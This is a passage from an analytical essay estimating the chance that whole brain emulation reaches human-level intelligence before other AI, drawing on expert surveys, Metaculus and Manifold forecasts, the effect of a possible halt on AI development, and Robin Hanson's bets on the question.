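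This objection narrows the gap but doesn't put emulation ahead. Researchers could test a general theory of the brain without copying a particular person. They could build a generic artificial brain and see whether it learns as people do, and if it reached human level, another kind of AI would have come first. Engineers also don't need a complete or even a correct theory of the brain, because a borrowed idea is useful to them if it makes their systems work better.

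How much emulation research helps other AI also depends on which part of emulation advances. Byrnes thinks that mapping connections would reveal little about how the cortex learns, because the map mostly records what one brain has already learned, not how it learned it. In 2023 Byrnes had the impression that complete human maps were possible in the 2030s if all went well, which is more optimistic than the costs and trends described earlier suggest. If such maps existed before anyone understood the brain well enough to build AI from that understanding, emulation could arrive at nearly the same time as other human-level AI. With great secrecy and some luck, emulations might be the only human-level digital minds for a few years.

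Emulation could take years longer than brain-inspired AI, even with a complete map of the brain. Byrnes lists four possible reasons. The brain's algorithms might run best on computers in a form that a person's memories can't be converted to. Engineers building brain-inspired AI might be able to use artificial substitutes for missing pieces that an emulation has to reproduce. The map might lack essential data, such as changes in which genes are active. An adult brain has spent its life controlling one body, so it might adapt badly to a simulated one.

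The argument lowers the chance that emulation comes first. It also makes the two arrival dates more correlated, because discoveries about the brain bring both closer. It matters most if today's AI methods stall, which is when emulation would otherwise have its best chance. Byrnes expects language models to level off before they can transform the world but is still pessimistic about emulation coming first. In the earlier example where the rival's hazard was equally likely to be 20% or 2%, emulation had a 12.7% chance of coming first, almost all of it from the 2% case. If brain-inspired AI arrived first in half of the 2% cases where emulation would otherwise have come first, that chance would fall to about 6%.

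### How AI would speed up emulation

AI could help with nearly every stage of emulation, from tracing neurons to designing experiments. If it were already as capable as a person, or more so, emulation might follow quite soon. The 2026 forum memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates how soon, assuming that very capable AI removes every obstacle except the physical ones. Three stages would remain, largely one after another:

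1. **Learning rules, 3 to 12 months.** Researchers run the experiments on lab-grown neurons described earlier, and each batch of cells takes one to three months to mature. If molecular simulations can replace most of the experiments, two batches might be enough, one to find the rules and one to check them. Otherwise it would take three or four.
2. **Mouse validation, 2 to 4 months.** Researchers scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. If they used the wrong chemical markers or too coarse a resolution, they have to correct the mistake and scan another.
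3. **Human scan, 2 to 4 months.** Technicians prepare and image the brain with a huge number of microscopes working in parallel. More rounds of staining would take proportionally more time and money.

These ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's summary gives about 6 months if nearly everything works the first time, and more realistically over 12. The fast version would also need about $10 billion of equipment. A three-month human scan would need roughly 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan and far more than now exist. Factories could make them during the experiments on learning rules.

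More intelligence would not remove these delays, because cells take time to grow and the chemical preparation of a brain takes at least several weeks. A scan destroys the brain, so a team that missed something cannot scan the same person again. The memo also argues that even a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to find a much faster way to scan, because petabytes of information specific to one person are spread through the whole brain in structures about 15 nanometres across. That seems reasonable for known methods, but it is hard to be confident that a superintelligence could not invent a faster one.

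If the memo is roughly right, human-level AI in 2032 could lead to a human emulation in 2033 or 2034, decades before most of Sandberg's dates. The emulation would still come second, because the AI that sped up the work would already have reached human level.

If emulation usually follows human-level AI by a year or two, the two dates are strongly correlated, because anything that moves the date of AI moves the date of emulation by about the same amount. Forecasters who expect AI soon should then also expect emulation soon, without raising their estimate of the chance that it comes first. They should also expect little from extra spending on emulation now, at least for this purpose. By the memo's estimate, everything the field achieves before human-level AI would shorten the later sequence by only half a month to three months.

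Hanson and the memo both expect the second technology to arrive within a year or two of the first, but in Hanson's scenario emulations come first. If they arrived when other AI was halfway to human level, the world economy would still have to double about ten times, at past rates of progress, before other AI caught up. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every month or so, so this would take about ten months of calendar time. Emulations running much faster than people could experience centuries in that period.

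AI that has not yet reached human level can affect which route gets there first, because it can help with brain emulation in the meantime. It already traces neurons and may learn to predict their behavior from a scan. Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with "dozens of sequential dependencies". Handling animals and tissue can't be rushed, and the work depends on skills that take people years to learn.

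The same tools also speed up AI research, probably by more, because most of that research happens on computers, where experiments can be repeated without waiting for cells to grow. Suppose AI tools brought all of Sandberg's dates for emulation forward by five years. If the hazard for other kinds of AI stayed at 10%, emulation's chance of coming first would rise from about 4% to 7%. If the tools also doubled that hazard to 20%, emulation's chance would instead fall to about 2%. Early AI tools therefore raise emulation's chance of coming first only if they speed up laboratory work nearly as much as they speed up AI research, and there is little sign of that so far.

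### What a halt to AI development would do

A long halt to AI development is probably the most plausible way for emulation to come first. Governments might impose one after a disaster, or because they came to believe that more capable AI was too dangerous. The halt would have to begin before AI reached human level, so emulation could not follow the memo's timetable of a year or so, which requires help from AI that the halt would prevent. Emulation research would have to proceed at something like its ordinary pace.

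A halt starting at the end of 2026 would have to last just over 20 years to reach Schons's optimistic date in the late 2040s, and roughly 40 to 70 years to reach the dates Schons calls conservative. It would have to last 37 years to reach 2064, the median of the successful runs in Sandberg's model. If the model assumes a steady exponential trend in computing, its median is almost 90 years away. If copying a particular person takes ten years longer than these estimates allow, the halt would also have to last ten years longer.

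A shorter halt would still make emulation more likely to come first. The figures below use Sandberg's main distribution and assume that work on emulation continues as before, that other AI cannot arrive during the halt, and that its hazard of arriving is 10% a year afterwards.

| Length of a halt starting now | Chance that emulation comes first |
|---|---|
| No halt | 4% |
| 10 years | 12% |
| 20 years | 26% |
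| 30 years | 42% |
| 40 years | 55% |

In this calculation, emulation is more likely than not to come first only if the halt lasts at least about 35 years. The chance can't rise above 80%, because 20% of runs of Sandberg's model never reach emulation.

These are long times for an international agreement to hold, especially when breaking it could be very profitable. If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 32% chance of lasting 22 years and a 15% chance of lasting 37. The memo gives a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit a moratorium at all, assuming emulations would be useful during one. That figure is only a rough guess, but a 10% chance of a 30-year halt would raise emulation's overall chance of coming first from about 4% to 8%, which is enough to include the possibility in a forecast.

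The effect of a halt depends on what it covers. A ban on training more capable de novo AI would delay that route and leave the pace of emulation mostly unchanged, making progress on the two less correlated. If money and researchers then moved to emulation, the ban would speed up emulation while slowing de novo AI. This shift could matter because the memo puts spending on emulation at only tens of millions of dollars a year, and a billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times as much. The field could not absorb that much money quickly, since training people and building laboratories takes years, but a halt lasting decades would give it time.

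A general limit on large computing clusters would help emulation much less. The memo estimates that a single human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI. A ban on clusters of that size would stop emulation too, unless it made an exception. Strict limits on machine learning could also slow the work of tracing neurons and predicting their behaviour from scans. Rules like these would delay both routes, so emulation would gain much less than the table suggests.

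A halt on other AI research would probably delay emulation, even if emulation research were exempt. If other AI has a 10% chance each year of reaching human level without a halt, it would take ten years on average, and it might then produce an emulation a year or two later. With a halt, people would have to do most of the work on emulation themselves and might not finish until the 2060s or later. A halt could therefore make emulation much more likely to come first while pushing back its expected date by decades.

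## What experts have said when asked

Researchers have often asked experts when human-level AI will arrive, but seldom which kind will arrive first. The most direct attempt was a short paper form handed out at a conference in Oxford in January 2011. Other surveys covered related matters, such as which research would help most, or what sort of computer would first be conscious. Using those answers to estimate the probability that one kind will arrive first takes some care.

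### Two gatherings in 2011

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll of people who attended the Oxford conference on machine intelligence. The conference's host, the Future of Humanity Institute, had published the roadmap for brain emulation three years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as one that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

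One question was how similar the first such machine would be to the human brain. People had to circle the most likely of three options, and 32 did so:

- 8 chose "extremely close to biology", with whole brain emulation and uploading given as the examples.
- 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology".
- 12 chose "completely artificial", related to the brain as planes are to birds.

Three quarters of these 32 people expected something other than emulation to come first, counting brain-inspired AI as non-emulation because it doesn't copy an individual's brain. But Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Even if the 32 had been a random sample of experts, the 95% confidence interval for emulation's share would be about 13% to 42%.

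That share is also a count of votes, not an average probability. A respondent who circled emulation, one of three options, thought it at least 33% likely, and one who circled another option could still have given emulation up to 50%. The respondents' average probability for emulation could therefore have been as low as 8% or as high as 62%. Respondents gave probabilities on the same form for what type of organisation would build the machine, so they could have been asked for them here too.

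People at the conference were asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was within five years. Of the 24 who answered, 8 mentioned emulating or uploading a brain, usually an animal's. The group was not typical of scientists. Sandberg and Bostrom describe it as self-selected and suspect that some visitors had come together and shared the same views. They also compare the result with a survey at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, where respondents strongly favoured designs that combined several methods. The 2009 form listed more methods, which may partly explain the difference.

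Later in 2011 the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held a two-day workshop after its annual Singularity Summit. The participants discussed whether anyone should try to speed up brain emulation. They thought brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before emulation. Their collective best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation, mainly because they thought doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner.

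The workshop's estimates agree with Byrnes and Bostrom's argument that partial knowledge of the brain becomes useful to AI engineers before it is enough to copy anyone's brain. They add little independent support, though, because estimates reached through group discussion are closer to one opinion than to many, and the report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the workshop gathered them.

### Why "contribute" differs from "arrive first"

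*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom invited about 549 people from four groups, and 170 responded. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it. Respondents could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked.

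Twenty-nine percent of respondents ticked whole brain emulation. The percentages for all the options add up to about 470%, so the average person ticked between four and five of them, and emulation received only about 6% of all the ticks. Neither figure is the probability that emulation comes first, because respondents weren't asked that and several approaches can contribute to the same machine. Someone who expected brain scans to inspire better neural networks, and expected those networks to reach human level decades before any upload, could reasonably have ticked emulation.

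The 29% figure for emulation also depends heavily on who they asked. Emulation was ticked by 46% of respondents who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The conference group had a 65% response rate, compared with 29% for the most-cited researchers and 10% for members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. It therefore supplied 72 of the 170 responses and roughly two thirds of the ticks for emulation. Without that group, the overall figure would have been about 16%.

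Neither group is an obvious authority. The conference-goers had probably thought more about unusual routes to human-level AI, but they had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, hosted by the same people who ran the survey. The most-cited researchers knew more about ordinary AI, but few had probably studied brain scanning. Zero out of 29 is also compatible with a true figure of up to about 10% among such researchers.

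The invited experts who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and got three more responses. These did not suggest that sceptics had been less likely to reply, but three responses are too few to rule this out.

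Some respondents seem to have ticked boxes casually. About 30 ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 10%. Unless most of the 30 skipped the question about dates, they can't have meant the tick literally. Müller and Bostrom included the list partly to get people thinking about what such a machine would involve before they were asked for a date, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance".

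The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks trained on very large datasets. Fewer than 40% of respondents selected neural networks and fewer than 36% selected large datasets, while cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%. The respondents, mostly computer scientists, did not clearly identify the most productive approach of the following decade, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their views about emulation.

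### The first conscious computer

The closest recent question is in Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey, in which they asked 67 experts on digital minds to divide 100% among four possibilities for the first computer system capable of subjective experience. The median answers were 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else, such as a quantum computer, and 20% for no such system ever existing. Excluding the last possibility, brain simulation has about a fifth of the remaining probability.

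The 15% is considerably higher than the 4% that follows from Sandberg's dates and a 10% hazard for other AI, but it concerns the first digital mind rather than the first human-level AI. Someone who expects language models to match people at every task by 2030 without experiencing anything, and expects the first emulation in 2070, would say that a brain simulation will probably be the first digital mind but has almost no chance of being the first human-level AI. The 15% therefore includes cases where emulation comes first only because the AI that preceded it wasn't conscious.

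Caviola and Saad asked experts for the chance that digital minds would exist before AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5%, which covers digital minds of every type. One reason given in written comments for expecting AGI first was that emulation would take a long time and could come first only if countries coordinated a moratorium on AGI built with machine learning. Another was the record of big brain simulation projects, including Europe's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and missed many of its goals.

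Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and they warn that the sample probably has too many people who take digital minds seriously. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 varied widely with background. It was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so their figure is unreliable, but a survey with more forecasters and fewer specialists might have had quite different headline results.

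### What neuroscientists and AI researchers expect

Neuroscientists' forecasts for brain emulation are much later than those from engineering models. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The median respondent expected an emulation of the roundworm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. In Sandberg's model, half of the successful runs produce a human emulation by 2064, about sixty years before the survey's median date.

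The sample is much larger than the others, but the response rates were low: 12.1% among researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 7.3% among those listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Each researcher invited was offered a $75 or $20 gift card, which may have attracted some people without strong views on the subject. Few neuroscientists work on emulation, so most respondents were probably estimating something they had never tried to plan in detail. They do, however, know first-hand how slowly brain research goes.

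They were also divided on whether a scan could be enough to emulate a brain. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a successful emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain. Schons's dates depend on a very similar assumption, that software will learn to predict how neurons behave from a scan alone.

AI researchers have also taken part in much larger surveys, but the main questions were about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. An emulation that could do every task would also count, so strictly 2047 is a date for whichever kind of AI arrives first.

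Wording matters a great deal in these surveys. The same researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, although such machines could presumably do every job. Even with a single definition, changing how the question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The two routes look almost level if the neuroscientists' 2125 is compared with 2116, but nearly eighty years apart if it is compared with 2047. Both AI dates are also three years old, and the leading models have improved enormously since.

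### Dates from November 2026

Several people who follow AI closely have recently given much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

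Patel's mind changed mostly because of mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems. Patel accepts that these systems have shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but thinks AI research depends less on that than mathematics does, because a laboratory mainly wants to know which training method works. A machine that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore make rapid progress. Epoch AI's experiment, in which models failed to match a training method that people had recently developed, is some evidence against this.

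Two weeks later Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up a lot once AI does all the research. Erdil thinks there isn't yet enough evidence that this self-improvement would continue for long.

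According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

These statements can be used to estimate the hazard rate for other AI, though none of them is about emulation. A median of 2040 corresponds to a constant hazard of about 5% a year. Reading Patel's "by 2030" as a median gives about 20%. The table combines these rates with two sets of dates for emulation, again on the assumption that the two routes are independent. For the neuroscientists' dates, the probability of emulation is assumed to be zero before 2040 and spread evenly between the years they gave.

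| Dates for emulation | Other AI at 5% a year (Erdil) | Other AI at 10% a year | Other AI at 20% a year (Patel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's model | 15% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Neuroscientists' survey | 4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The figures in the Erdil and Patel columns are probably too high as estimates of when each expects human-level AI. Full automation and matching the best expert in every field are both harder than matching people across most cognitive tasks, so human-level AI should arrive somewhat before either date. Even Erdil, the most cautious of these speakers, expects it far sooner than Hanson, who estimates a century or more.

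These views also come from a few people who talk to one another, and one podcaster published them all within a month. People with firm opinions are more likely to be heard than researchers without them. A forecaster who can't tell whether Erdil or Patel is closer to the truth should average the chances that follow from their views. With Sandberg's dates, this gives emulation about an 8% chance of coming first, nearly all of it from the possibility that Erdil is right.

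## Crowd forecasts, prediction markets and a bet

Expert surveys record each person's answer once, and most have been about arrival dates. Since 2016, Metaculus has asked directly whether emulation or another kind of AI will arrive first, and its users can change their answers at any time. Other crowds have forecast related events, sometimes by trading play money, and at least two people have bet against Robin Hanson's prediction that emulations will arrive first.

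### The 2016 question since it opened

The Metaculus community prediction, which combines users' forecasts, was 5% after 408 forecasts, probably in early 2021 or before. By September 2024 it was 2%, according to a list of similar questions beside *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability*, a question by the Metaculus user Anthony. The prediction was 1.5% when the forecast question had 429 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts between 1% and 3%, and 1.3% in October 2025, when it had 434. Some Metaculus lists show only whole numbers, so the 2% may have been a rounded 1.5%, and the only clear change is the fall from 5%.

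Neither side has won yet. The question was still open in October 2025. Between July and October 2026, Metaculus users were still forecasting when the first general AI system would arrive and whether mind uploading would come first.

If nothing else changes, several years without human-level AI of any kind should usually raise emulation's chance of coming first. The forecast fell instead, so forecasters must have become more optimistic about other kinds of AI or more pessimistic about emulation, unless different people were forecasting.

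Few people still seem to be forecasting which technology will arrive first. The 2016 question gained only five forecasters between the 1.5% and 1.3% readings. The newer question, on whether uploading will happen before AGI, went from 89 forecasters in November 2025 to 92 in the second half of 2026. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but that makes little difference if hardly anyone enters new ones.

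Old forecasts probably overstate the chance that emulation comes first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that most people had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. A forecaster who last updated in 2024 may therefore underestimate the chance that other AI arrives early.

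### Whether the forecasts agree

Other Metaculus questions provide a check on the 1.3%. One is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), which defines AGI by a set of tests. Another is *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (Aldred, 2024).

| Forecast | Sept 2024 to Feb 2025 | Oct to Nov 2025 | July to Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation is the first route to human-level AI | 2% | 1.3% | |
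| Uploading happens before AGI | | 1% | 0.5% |
| Uploading has happened by five years after AGI | 1.5% | 1% | 4.5% |
| Median date of the first general AI | April 2030 | June 2033 | November 2030 |
| Median date of the first full emulation | | November 2073 | |

The first two rows cover nearly the same question and give nearly the same probability. The third row must be at least as high as the second, because an upload made before AGI also counts as one made by five years after AGI. In November 2025 both were 1%, which left almost no chance of a first upload in the five years after AGI. By the second half of 2026, the third row was four percentage points higher than the second.

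The forecast dates are harder to reconcile with the forecasts of which comes first. In autumn 2025, Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) listed a forecast that gave a 25% chance of a full emulation by December 2041 and a 25% chance of none before 2204. At about the same time, the forecast listed beside Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving after June 2045. Emulation comes first if it exists by December 2041 and general AI does not. If the two dates were independent, the chance of that case alone would be at least 25% × 25%, or just over 6%, but the forecasts for emulation coming first were 1% and 1.3%.

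These forecasts could all be right if the dates are strongly linked, so that nearly all the early emulations come after AGI and with its help. But that is hard to square with the answer to the five-year question. If uploading has only a 1% chance of happening by five years after AGI, about 24 of the 25 percentage points must come from futures in which AGI arrives by the end of 2036, more than five years pass, and someone then emulates a brain before the end of 2041. Interpolating between the quartiles gives AGI about a 57% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. In those futures, emulation would need a chance of about 40% in the few years left before 2042. It is hard to see why it would become so likely then, after having almost no chance in the first five years.

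A simpler explanation is that different people answered the questions. The emulation date had 173 forecasters, the five-year question 76, and the AGI date about 1,800. The forecasters may also have taken "emulated in full" and "mind uploading" to mean different things.

The rise to 4.5% in 2026 makes the forecasts more compatible, but 4.5% is still low given the forum memo's estimate that a human emulation could follow very capable AI within 7 to 20 months. Metaculus users expect very capable AI soon. Their median date for the first "weakly general" system is September 2027, and their median wait from then until superintelligence is 28 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2030. That is before their median date for general AI, another sign that the questions don't fit together well. Forecasters who accept those dates must doubt either the memo's timetable or that anyone would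 spend the money on an emulation.

The forecast of which comes first looks more trustworthy than the forecast of when emulation will arrive. The latest AGI forecast has a median of November 2030 and a 25% chance of arrival after October 2036, equivalent to a hazard of roughly 14–17% a year. Under Sandberg's dates for emulation, emulation has about a 4% chance of coming first if the AGI hazard is 10% a year, and a 0.7% chance if it is 20%. A forecast near 1% is therefore reasonable, especially for someone who adds extra years for copying a particular person. But the forecast of a 25% chance of emulation by 2041 is far above the estimate from Sandberg's model, which gives about 2% by 2040 for emulation without help from human-level AI.

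Forecasts of which will come first also seem slow to respond to news. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to 2033 by October. With Sandberg's dates, a delay that long would roughly double emulation's chance of coming first, but the forecast on the 2016 question was no higher in October 2025 than a year earlier.

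In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had an expected date in 2036, several years later than the Metaculus median. The two forecasts may not disagree, because an expected date is an average, and a small chance of AGI arriving very late can pull it well past the median.

### Play-money markets

On Manifold, people trade shares with play money called mana. A Yes share pays one mana if the event happens, so traders read a price of 0.38 as a 38% chance. The market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* is at that price, with seven traders and a trading volume of 324 mana. "AGI" there means human-level AI that is not an emulation. Harlan Stewart, who created the market, confirmed that it would resolve as Yes as soon as someone emulated a brain, even if AGI arrived between then and 2053.

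The 38% chance of emulation given no other AGI is too high to fit with a low chance of emulation coming first, even though another AGI will probably arrive. If emulation has at most a 1.3% chance of coming first, the 38% figure implies that the chance of no other AGI arriving is only about 3.4%. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after June 2045. The chance that it still hadn't arrived would have to fall from 25% to 3.4% within eight years of that date.

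Daniel Eth, one of the traders, argued in the market's comments that the price was too high. Eth's 2017 paper favoured emulation first on safety grounds, and Eth used to be much more optimistic about its chances. Eth now gives emulation about a 3% chance of arriving before any other AGI, mostly in futures where AGI takes a long time, and about a 1% chance of doing so by 2053. Eth also puts the chance of AGI by 2053 at roughly 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that it doesn't arrive by then. Dividing 1% by 40% gives 2.5%, about a fifteenth of the market price.

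Someone who agrees with Eth could buy No shares at 0.62 and expect to receive 1 in 2053. The 61% profit is in play money and comes to only about 1.8% a year over 26 years. If AGI arrives first, the condition fails and the buyer wins nothing. The market is also so small that a modest purchase would raise the price. Traders therefore have little reason to correct the price, even if they are sure it is wrong.

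Other Manifold markets on emulation are also small. In May 2025, *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* gave a 42% chance of an upload before 2045, based on six traders and 89 mana. In August 2025, *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* stood at 80% with 19 traders. It resolves as Yes only if more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that the person's identity survived. Interpolating between the Metaculus quartiles gives only about 55% by 2100, even though that forecast doesn't require philosophers to agree. Eth's reasoning is better evidence than any of these prices because anyone can check it and change the inputs.

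### Hanson's bets

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on the date of AGI, has bet Hanson that de novo AGI will come before emulations. Barnett also wrote a Metaculus question on the outcome, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In September 2024 its 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance, close to the 2% on the 2016 question at the time. They had little reason to trust Hanson's sense of how fast AI was moving, since he had also bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and forecasters gave that a 1% chance. In 2024 Hanson still expected emulations to arrive before other cheap AGI, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

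An earlier bet with Joshua Fox, which Hanson described on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, is about which kind of AGI will dominate first:

- **Trigger:** the first time that non-biological intelligence of at least human level routinely controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do. Human brains count towards the humans' total.
- **Winner:** Hanson, if emulation-based AGI controls more of that computing power at the time, and Fox if other AGI does.
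- **Stake:** whatever $3,000, invested in funds like the S&P 500 on the day of the bet, has become worth.
- **Void:** if the terms no longer make much sense, for example because nobody can tell whether a system is general or what controls which machines.

They later added a rule for designs that fall between an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular brain and general algorithms like those in AI journals at the time of the bet. Hanson wins if the dominant AGI is closer to the emulation. A model assembled from many people's brain scans could therefore win the bet for Hanson, but it would count against emulation on Metaculus because it copies no individual.

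The bet's trigger may also come long after the first human-level AI. Forecasts on Anthony's question about the computing power needed to match a human mind have a median of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second and a lower quartile of 6.8 × 10¹⁴. At the median, 8 billion brains equal more than a trillion of Nvidia's H100 chips, and at the lower quartile they equal about 5 billion. Forecasters also expect about 40% of the US population covered by the employment ratio to still have jobs five years after AGI, which suggests that AI would not displace people all at once. If one kind of AI followed the other within a year or two, the second to arrive could be in control when the bet is decided.

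Hanson expects emulations to win because complex systems such as cities, languages and legal codes accumulate a huge amount of detail that fits them to their surroundings. People usually adapt such systems instead of designing new ones from scratch. Human minds have even more of this detail, and the whole economy is fitted to them, so Hanson expects any new kind of mind that inherits it to have a large advantage. Language models have weakened this argument because they pick up much of the same detail from what people have written, so developers can now get it without copying a brain.

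The bet's even odds suggest only that Hanson and Fox each thought his own side at least 50% likely to win. Hanson wanted other people to name their own odds and stakes, which would have shown the odds at which the two sides balanced.

It is also hard to collect on a bet that could take a century to settle. In Econlib (2017), economist Bryan Caplan declined a different wager that Hanson offered, about whether people would see emulations as having feelings, and proposed bets on whether AIs would gain legal rights. Caplan would happily have let these run for a century, but "there's no convenient way to implement that". He suggested instead that Hanson pay immediately and that Caplan pay later if Hanson turned out to be right while both were alive. Under those terms, Hanson would get nothing if the change came after either of them had died.

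Bets with deadlines avoid some of these problems. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one between Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output will exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043, with energy use as an alternative trigger. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026), five people bet on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. One side put up $60,000 and the other $240,000, so the first side should expect to profit if it thinks such growth is more than 20% likely. These odds are more informative than even odds, and the participants will know the result within about seven years. A bet on the order of arrival could also have an end date, but Hanson would probably not accept a conveniently early one.

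### Scoring a probability near zero

Forecasters have little reason to work out whether emulation's chance is 1% or 0.1%, even on a website that keeps running until 2060. The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts score further below zero.

| Forecast for Yes | Score if the answer is No | Score if the answer is Yes |
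|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 |

If the answer is No, a forecast of 0.1% scores only 0.009 better than a forecast of 1%, but if the answer is Yes, it scores 2.3 worse. Someone who really believes 0.1% still gets a better score on average by entering 0.1% instead of 1%, but only by about 0.007. On an ordinary question, someone who enters a correct 70% instead of 50% gains about 0.08 on average, twelve times as much, and may find out the result within weeks.

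By the same arithmetic, unsure forecasters have a reason not to go very low. A forecast of 1% scores better on average than 0.1% whenever the true chance is above roughly 0.4%. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% would do best to enter the average, 0.55%, or 1% if they prefer to avoid decimals.

For years Metaculus did not accept forecasts below 1%, so someone who entered 1% may have meant either 1% or "as close to zero as the site allows". The lower quartile of exactly 1% in the reading from 429 forecasters is what one would expect if many of them had wanted to go lower. Metaculus now allows lower numbers, and forecasters have used them, as the 0.5% for uploading before AGI shows. Forecasters also disagreed far more than a median rounded to 1% or 2% shows. In December 2024, the lower quartile on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have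 happened?* was 0.1%, and the upper quartile was 30%.

Forecasters may not have to wait decades for their points, because the 2016 question resolves as No once another human-level AI exists. Someone who expects that in 2030 also expects to be scored soon afterwards. But Metaculus averages points over the question's lifetime, so people who join ten years after it opens have less incentive to forecast than those who start early. People who expect emulation to come first have to wait longest, since they mostly expect it to happen after a long delay in other AI.

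AI forecasters could at least keep forecasts from going stale, by updating every day their forecast of the order in which brain emulation and other AI reach human level. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such questions could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. However, Alexander lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge, and the 2016 question calls for a conditional forecast.

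It would also be hard to check whether a program was good at forecasts this close to zero. A single question is almost equally likely to resolve No whether the true chance is 1% or 0.1%. Nobody has 500 unrelated questions like this one, over which a 1% chance would produce about five Yes answers and a 0.1% chance would usually produce one or none.

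## Deciding whether human-level intelligence has been reached

A forecaster on the 2016 question has to predict both what AI will be able to do and what Metaculus will accept as human level. The wording is loose enough that today's AI may already qualify, in which case the answer is No, because nobody has emulated a human brain. It also allows a standard so strict that AI won't meet it for decades, which would leave emulation a reasonable chance of coming first.

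### What the 2016 criteria leave open

The Metaculus question resolves against emulation if someone first builds another digital entity that can match or exceed people in "most or all" of their "core" cognitive abilities. Metaculus didn't list these abilities, specify a test or name a judge, so in practice its staff will have to decide.

A test that requires human-level performance in most mental abilities is much easier to pass than one that requires it in all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities, using a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-5 got at least half marks on five, including full marks on two, and zero on one. Someone could fairly say that it had half of the core abilities, that it had a fifth of them, or that it clearly failed.

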